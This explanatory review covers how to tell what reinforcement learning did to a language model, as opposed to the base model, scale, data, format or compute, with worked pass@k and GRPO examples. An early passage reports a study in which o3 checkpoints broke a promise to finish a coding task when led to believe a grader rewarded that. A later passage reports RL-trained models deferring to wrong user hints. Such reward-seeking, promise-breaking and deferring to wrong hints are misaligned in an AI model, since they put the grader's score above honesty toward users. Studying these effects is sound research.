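# Baselines for separating the effects of reinforcement learning from base model, scale and data

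## What can be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, mainly to make the models better at mathematics, programming and tool use. It can also change traits that the developers never scored. Finding out what RL did to a model requires comparing it with something else, and what the result means depends on the comparison chosen.

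### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

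Several stages lie between those two outputs. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on less, more carefully chosen text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. RL usually follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one openly released model family. The models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and a short stage for long documents, then SFT, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL.

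The order of training stages varies, and the boundaries between them have blurred. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open family, went straight from midtraining to RL and had SFT afterwards. Its 1.9 trillion midtraining tokens already included records of AI agents at work, in the finished model's chat format. The starting model is the model at the point where RL begins. It may be the base model or a later version, and it may already have been trained on much of what RL will reward.

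During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint study gives the same test to several checkpoints from one RL run and looks for a trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training. The researchers tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader (the process that scores its outputs) would reward. They trained some copies of a checkpoint on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and other copies on documents describing one that rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. Copies of a late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the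 second. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two beliefs therefore grew from 16 points to 78, an increase that readers might naturally attribute to RL.

### One prompt, eight rollouts

Whether that is right depends on what an RL step does to a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output and the result is the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning rewards into weight changes. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used both on small counting problems. An example of a problem of this kind is to take the whole numbers from 10 to 60, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 3, and count what remains, which gives 9.

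The current model writes eight complete solutions, or rollouts, to this one prompt. Because it samples each token at random according to its probabilities, the eight differ. The checker gives 1 to every rollout that ends in 9 and 0 to the rest. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout *i* from its reward *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers it in the other six. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and many recipes add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started. The updated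 model then generates new rollouts for the next prompts.

If all eight rollouts in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success probability *p* per rollout, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong rollouts is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 99% at *p* = 0.5, 57% at 0.9 and under 8% at 0.01. A behaviour with probability 0.001 per rollout appears in only 0.8% of groups. Chaudhry's runs had 300 steps with eight prompts each, or 2,400 groups, so such a behaviour would have appeared in about 19 of them, unless the early appearances had already made it more common.

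The results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on how often the model produced the rewarded output before training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training showed no progress for about 40 steps, then climbed to 99.9%. One that started near 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it before training stayed at zero.

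Two features of the procedure make its effects hard to read. The first is that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so whatever successful rollouts have in common grows along with success, whether or not it helped. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into a formula known from evolutionary biology as the Price equation. Let *s* score how strongly an output shows some trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Then the change in the average level of the trait is

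$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

for any trait that one can read off the output itself. The reward does not appear in the formula. It acts only through *ω*, so a trait that nobody rewards will spread if it tends to occur in rewarded outputs. A trait that no output shows has no variance, and its level cannot move.

The effective training data also shift during the run. On Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty prompts, the share of groups without signal rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. The prompt list stayed the same, but late in the run the model was learning from a much smaller part of it.

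### The causal question

Researchers use checkpoint studies to find out how an RL checkpoint differs from what the same base model would have been without the RL signal. They can't observe that counterfactual model directly, so they have to approximate it with a comparison arm, a model or sampling procedure that shares some features of the RL run and lacks others.

No single comparison arm is correct, because "without the RL signal" doesn't specify what the base model gets instead. It might receive no further training, another kind of training on the same prompts, or more ordinary text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for studying how training produces behaviour, describe the same problem in work that traces behaviour back to training examples. Researchers often confuse the question of what would happen if they reshuffled the data and retrained with the question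 of how each example affected one finished model. Biderman and colleagues also distinguish following a single run step by step, as a checkpoint study does, from varying the conditions across runs, as comparison arms do.

### Five rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for a behaviour that seems new after RL is that the base model could already produce it, and it only became more frequent. Tests usually record one answer per question, often the one the model reaches by always taking the most probable token. A solution that the base model finds one time in five can therefore count as a failure before RL and a new success after it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. When given 64 tries per problem, the model from before RL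 solved all 29. A quantity called pass@k can be used to measure this properly. Making a solution more reliable is still a real effect of training, but it is different from creating a new solution.

A change in a model's output format, or in when it stops generating, can also be mistaken for a change in ability. Du and colleagues graded answers both strictly, requiring the right answer inside the prescribed wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper. Over a short RL run, strict accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper rose from 9% to 53%, while lenient accuracy moved much less. Lenient accuracy rose clearly, from 30% to 41%, only after 2,000 further training steps. Agents show the same pattern. In *K2-Horizon*, the reward for office-type tasks rose by 21 points during RL, but the task score itself rose by only 11. The rest of the gain came from avoiding penalties, chiefly for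 malformed tool calls. The share of attempts containing an invalid call fell from 32% to almost zero in about 30 steps.

Chaudhry isolated the format effect by running GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer, right or wrong. Average accuracy over eight sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Accuracy on the most probable answer fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%, whereas a reward for correctness raised it to 78.7%. Each control is a single run, but the results make it hard to attribute a gain in sampled accuracy to better reasoning without first checking whether format explains it.

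A difference in how often models finish their answers can also be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. Chaudhry scored any output that hit the length limit as wrong, as many studies do. An early version of the supervised runs left out the token that ends an answer, which raised the share of cut-off outputs to 36%, and Chaudhry had to restart those runs. The limit may also have hidden a gain from GRPO, which made outputs longer, because it cut off between 20% and 55% of them on the hardest problems.

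The effect of extra compute can also be mistaken for an effect of RL. An RL checkpoint has had more training than its starting model, and more training of almost any useful kind might have helped. A random reward is a partial check, since it keeps the prompts and the number of updates but removes the information from the reward. In Chaudhry's setting it cut accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, so updating alone did not produce the gain. This does not show what the same compute would have achieved if used to train on good text. It is also not obvious how to match the compute, because on the mixed prompts GRPO took 300 optimiser steps over 23 million tokens, while the supervised alternative took 1,992 steps over 16 million.

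An apparent effect of reinforcement learning may come from the prompts and data rather than the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. They kept the reward rule constant and varied how often the hints were right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint on the test. Because the hints tied deference to success, this result doesn't show that RL in general makes models defer to users. Supervised training on correct answers to the same prompts might well teach the same habit, and only a comparison with such training can test this. Data from earlier training stages can also be mistaken for an effect of RL. Ettinger and colleagues warn that random rewards can look as effective as real ones if test questions have leaked into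 midtraining, and that repairing a prompt template can improve results more than the RL itself. For their RL runs from the base model, they therefore filtered the prompts to remove overlaps with the pretraining and midtraining data.

Finally, the result may be specific to one base model or size. Clay and colleagues trained two model families with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests, but an Olmo 3 model that had been through SFT fell from 86% to about 32% on a school mathematics test. Testing only one family would have led to the wrong general conclusion. Size and starting point also matter. When the *K2-Horizon* developers applied their mathematics recipe to a late midtraining checkpoint of their 0.9-billion-parameter model, the variety of its outputs collapsed and performance fell. Biderman and colleagues point out that even repeating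 a run with another random seed can change a finding.

Each rival explanation has an experimental arm that tests it. Two of these arms are best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Best-of-n draws *n* outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. RFT is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs that passed the checker.

| Rival explanation | Arm that tests it |
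|---|---|
| The behaviour was already there and became more frequent | Repeated sampling and best-of-n from the base model |
| The output format or the stopping changed | An RL run rewarded for format alone, with strict and lenient grading |
| The extra training compute did it | Continued pretraining of the base model at matched compute |
| The prompts and data did it | SFT or RFT on the same prompts |
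| The result is peculiar to this base model or size | The same RL recipe on other base models and sizes |

### Why early against late is not enough

Comparing an early with a late checkpoint from the same run does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the late checkpoint has also had more updates, seen more prompts and had longer to settle into a format. Both checkpoints also come from the same base model, so the comparison can't show whether the difference depends on that model.

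The measured effect of RL also depends on when the early checkpoint was saved. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the total strengthening of the internal features they tracked, many of them tied to formatting, was complete within 50 steps. Measuring from a checkpoint at step 10 would count most of that strengthening as an effect of RL, while measuring from step 100 would leave most of it out. An early checkpoint also doesn't show how the base model behaved. If a behaviour went from rare to common before the first checkpoint was saved, the study will show no change.

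Checks within a single run can weaken some rival explanations. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, with no grader involved, and found that the gaps changed comparatively little between checkpoints. That counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to any belief about any authority. The team also examined whether later checkpoints absorb the invented documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length, and judged that neither accounted for the trend. These checks make it more likely that the model's behaviour really changed, but they do not show that the reward caused the change, because the study has no copy of the early checkpoint that was trained for equally long on the same tasks without the grader's verdicts. The evidence also comes from one run of one model family, as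 Højmark and colleagues acknowledge.

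## How is it measured what the base model can already do?

The comparison that takes the least compute uses the base model without further training. Researchers give it the same problems as the RL checkpoint, let it try each one many times, and count its successes. How much they can learn from this depends on the number of attempts and on how they prompt the model, sample from it and grade its answers.

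### Estimating pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The true value of *p* is unknown, so it has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* sampled attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, showed that using this estimate makes the calculated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts too low on average. The curve of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that all *k* attempts fail, bends upwards, so underestimating *p* raises that chance by more than overestimating *p* by the same amount lowers it.

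The paper's alternative is to count subsets. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimate is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* attempts, picked without looking at the results, are *k* independent attempts. All *k* attempts in a subset fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the expected fraction of subsets without a success is also (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If fewer than *k* attempts fail, every subset contains a success and the estimate is 1.

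Suppose the base model solves a problem in 2 of 64 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2/64, or 0.03. For 16 attempts, most of the terms cancel:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{62}{16}}{\binom{64}{16}} = 1 - \frac{48 \times 47}{64 \times 63} \approx 0.44$$

The obvious method would have given 0.40.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and two models with the same average accuracy can have different pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, compares two models that both have a pass@1 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem half the time approaches a pass@k of 1 as *k* grows, whereas one that always solves the same half of the problems stays at 0.5.

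The formula also requires independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, criticises evaluators who set *n* to the number of test cases run on a single program, even though one program counts as one attempt regardless of how many tests are run on it.

### What a finite number of attempts can show

A base model that fails 64 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁴ = 0.05 for the success rate *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.6%. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the upper limit drops to about 0.3%, but no finite number of failures brings it to zero.

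A model that fails to solve a problem in *k* attempts might still solve it with more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A claim that RL produced expansion, meaning successes that the base model doesn't reach, is therefore meaningful only with a stated sampling budget.

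Chance can also produce apparent expansion. If the base model and the RL checkpoint both solve a problem 1% of the time, there is a 25% chance that the checkpoint solves it at least once in 64 attempts while the base model never does. The opposite result is equally likely, so a fair comparison has to count both. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, subtracts one count from the other, using eight attempts per problem. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and, by resampling the problems or reading the solutions, confirmed only 3.5% of these wins. Eight attempts are very few, since a model with a 10% success rate fails all eight 43% of the time.

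*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes reporting a range for the underlying success rate instead of pass@k. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and all 64 attempts fail, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 4.5%, which is more informative than reporting zero.

### Choices that change the base model's score

These calculations treat the evaluation set-up as fixed, but changing it can greatly change a base model's success rate. Prompt wording alone can matter as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised scores by 24.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two base models specialised in mathematics. The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can also raise or lower scores. *A Sober Look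 at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without the template, and notes that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one.

Worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot examples, show a base model what an answer should look like. Yue and colleagues left them out because examples might also affect the reasoning, and gave the base and RL-trained models the same prompt. This is the right way to measure what changed under one prompt. To test whether training was needed at all, the base model should get the examples, since adding them takes almost no effort.

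Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated attempts add nothing. A related setting, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens. Across nine models, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that raising either setting improved an RL-trained model's pass@k at large *k*, because it restored some of the variety that training had removed. Using the same temperature for the base model and the RL checkpoint can therefore put the RL checkpoint at a disadvantage in a pass@k comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning these settings separately for each model.

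A cap on output length can make a model seem unable to solve problems that it can solve with more tokens. Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. With caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often the model finished within the cap. On problems where the RL models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token cap, they scored 0.68 at that cap and the starting models scored 0.44. The starting models scored 0.80 on the same problems when allowed 64,000 tokens. Shorter solutions are a benefit of RL, but they are not evidence of new knowledge. A cap can also bias the comparison against the RL model. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose base model gives short answers, learned to write longer ones, and the share of its outputs that finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to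 65%.

The measured score also depends on the program that extracts the answer from the model's output. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same stored outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained version on 500 school science questions in different ways. When the program accepted only answers inside a LaTeX box, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points. The gain fell to 9.8 points when the program also accepted answers stated in the text, and to 1.0 when it accepted still more forms of answer. The base model had often written the correct letter in an ordinary sentence, which the first program did not count.

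Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lyu attributes 82% of the measured gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics to this change of format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, the figure was about 2%. That pair's base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. The correction therefore has to be measured for each pair, which requires only the models' stored outputs.

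Sampling many times also increases the number of lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer in just 64 attempts. Code is much harder to guess, because a program has to pass all of its unit tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's success on those problems, although the sample is small.

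### Papers that reported low baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay about seven widely shared RL papers. They compared the papers' pre-RL scores with official or standardised results and found that most were much too low. In some cases, a model's score after RL was lower than its properly measured score before RL. They suspected that poor prompts, temperatures, length limits and answer parsing had caused the low pre-RL scores.

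Two of the seven papers are Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. A summary of the essay, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the other five as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

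Papers can report very different baselines for the same model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Shao and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Shao and colleagues reported gains of 29.1 points from training with correct rewards and 21.4 from training with random ones. Measured from the higher baseline, these gains would shrink to about 14 and 6 points.

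That subtraction mixes two evaluation set-ups, so it is not quite fair. A better set-up might have raised the trained model's score as well. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. They asked researchers to release trained checkpoints and individual outputs, which would allow a proper test.

The Spurious Rewards team replied that different prompts produce different baselines and that their findings held across several prompts. They found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without training. This supports their explanation of the differing baselines, but it also strengthens the essay's main objection, because the gain is almost as large as the one from RL with random rewards.

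A later version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes a control for format. They had trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL on a single problem, which raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Rewarding the model only for giving an answer the grader could read raised the score to 65.0%. Format training accounts for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained, which leaves 8.6 for everything else.

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide the fairest test because they evaluated released RL models and base models in the same set-up. The table shows their MATH-500 results alongside those of Wang and colleagues. Oat-Zero is a pair of RL models trained from the two base models.

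| Model and evaluation | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Wang and colleagues | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Base model, Hochlehnert and colleagues | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| RL for format only, Wang and colleagues | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| Oat-Zero, Hochlehnert and colleagues | 73.5% | 79.4% |

For the 7B model, better evaluation recovers almost all of the gain from format training. But Oat-Zero still beats the properly evaluated base models by 22 and 15 points, so low baselines exaggerated the effect of RL on these models but don't explain all of it. RL models built on a model already trained on long reasoning did worse in the same tests, and most showed no significant gain.

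### Why pass@k is not the same as accuracy

Pass@k is one of several ways to summarise repeated attempts, and they can give completely different results. In Wang and colleagues' training problem, the solution is a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3% (eight attempts). The table shows the result each measure would give if these attempts were graded by the key.

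| Measure | Question it answers | Result on this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | How often does one sampled attempt succeed? | 0.06 |
| Pass@16 | Does at least one of 16 attempts succeed? | 0.67 |
| Majority voting | Is the most common answer correct? | No, because it is 12.7 |
| Best-of-n | Can a given scorer pick out a correct answer? | Depends on the scorer |
| Greedy accuracy | Is the single output at temperature zero correct? | Needs a separate run |

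Best-of-n equals pass@n if the scorer has the answer key. A scorer that checked the arithmetic would choose 12.7 and be marked wrong. Pass@k is therefore the right measure of whether the base model can produce a correct answer, but a user without an answer key can't get that performance. Greedy accuracy is closer to what such a user gets, but it doesn't measure whether the model can produce less probable solutions.

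Comparing the two models also requires the same measure and the same number of attempts for both. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises papers that give the RL model many attempts and the base model only one or five. It recommends plotting success against the number of attempts, *k*, for both models, which also shows whether one curve overtakes the other.

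### Agents have a second budget

An agent acts in rounds. It might run a search, read the result, and use it to choose the next search. More attempts do not make up for too few rounds per attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must first find the director's name and then look up that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help unless the model already knows or guesses one of the two facts.

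Zhai and colleagues therefore define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most *T* rounds. The estimator is the same as before, with *c* replaced by the number of successes at that limit:

$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

At *T* = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. If raising *T* helps much more than raising *k*, the model lacked information from its environment that more samples would not have supplied.

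The researchers ran 64 new attempts per problem at each of five limits on the number of rounds, ranging from zero to five. They define expansion as solving a problem that the base agent could not solve with any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts can't establish that further attempts would also fail.

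## Does reinforcement learning mostly make existing behaviour more frequent?

When models are sampled repeatedly on each problem, the RL model solves more problems on the first attempt, but the base model often catches up after tens or hundreds of attempts and sometimes overtakes it. This pattern is the main evidence for sharpening, the view that RL makes outputs the base model already produces more likely.

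### Why the curves cross

A toy case with two problems shows how the reversal can happen. The base model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts. The RL model solves one of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | RL model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

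Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured a similar pattern on puzzles about family relationships. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved 14% of the puzzles with one attempt and all of them with 1,024. ProRL, an RL-trained version of the same model, solved 84% with one attempt but only 88% with 1,024. The two models solved the same share with 64 attempts.

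Sharpening alone does not make the curves cross. Wu and colleagues prove this for an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each correct output by *e*^β, where β sets how strongly the reward counts, and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model solved a problem with probability *c* before the update, it now solves it with probability

$$c' = \frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

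which is never lower than *c*. With *e*^β = 81, both toy problems would rise from 10% to 90%, and pass@64 would stay close to 1.

When the curves really cross, training has therefore also made some problems harder for the model. This is likely because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a behaviour that RL strengthens on one problem can make another harder to solve. The reward can't correct this on test problems because it is never computed on them.

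### The evidence from mathematics and code

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They added two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition. All models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per output. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

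The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL version at *k* = 128. On AIME24, the stronger RL models led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but were behind at the largest *k*. Yue and colleagues found the same trend in programming and in mathematics with images, where they compared RL models with starting models that had already been fine-tuned.

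Nearly all the problems that the RL models solved were also solved by their starting models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a block of programming problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model missed and missed four that the starting model solved.

Guessing could account for some of the base model's successes, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning. This left 18 problems, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the remaining problems with a success rate below 5%. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five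 of six, and the RL model for four of six. These are small numbers, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming results.

To follow coverage during training, the team ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 similar problems for testing.

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
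|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, accuracy on the test problems had more than doubled and coverage had fallen by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, while test coverage fell by another 4.4 points. At 128 problems per step, the full run went through the training set about 29 times. Much of the later drop in coverage may therefore come from overfitting to a small set of problems, which a larger set might have avoided.

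Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. The trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts, against 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model. In this controlled experiment, RL made the model much more reliable and left its coverage almost unchanged. The large losses in coverage came from the released models and from long training.

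Part of the lost coverage comes from less varied outputs. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. The tests can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model learned from the text of a far more capable model, while the RL model received only feedback on its own attempts.

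### Whether RL solutions look familiar to the base model

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the base model already contains the RL model's reasoning. They relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an output of *T* tokens, to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

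They picked two AIME24 problems at random, sampled 16 outputs per problem from both Qwen2.5-7B and its RL version, and measured the perplexity of every output under the base model. The RL outputs had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most predictable outputs.

Two problems are too few to support a claim about all of the RL model's reasoning. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide a single improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the whole solution a million times less probable. Low perplexity therefore shows that the RL outputs resemble text the base model typically writes, but not that the base model would produce the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

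Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at individual tokens instead. The starting model, Qwen3-14B, continued 32 mathematics prompts by 64 tokens each, always choosing the most probable token. Verma then computed the log-probability of each token under both the starting model and a checkpoint from RL step 200. Half of the total change in log-probability fell on the 5% of tokens where the starting model was least certain.

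This fits sharpening, since RL seems to have acted mostly where the model's probability was already split among several continuations. But some of the pattern comes from how probabilities are calculated. If training raises a token's score by a small amount δ, its log-probability changes by about (1 − *p*)δ, which is 50 times larger at *p* = 0.5 than at *p* = 0.99. The starting model also generated all of the text, so the measurement would miss any line of reasoning that only the RL model would begin.

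### Newer tests

Du and colleagues also report the starting model's pass@k on the 29 school problems that RL had fixed. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 0.235 with one attempt, 0.60 with four, 0.91 with 16 and 1 with 64. But such problems are easy for a model specialised in mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

The same team looked for sharpening inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on the starting model and all RL checkpoints together, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout the run. Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps.

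Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without training it. Strict accuracy, which depends on the answer format, rose to 19.2%, about the same as after RL. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. This is good evidence that the starting model could already produce the format that RL made common, but much weaker evidence about reasoning. When they injected a separate set of features that the model needs for arithmetic, they recovered only a small fraction of the gain from RL.

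Facts are a cleaner test than reasoning, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. The reward was another language model's verdict on whether each answer was right or wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen.

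RL could not have taught the models these facts, so it must have made the facts easier to retrieve. The sampling results are consistent with this. With one or two attempts, the RL models did as well as the starting models did with 16 or 32, and the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. The RL models kept their lead through at least 64 attempts, unlike those in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, so RL sharpened these models without an evident loss of coverage.

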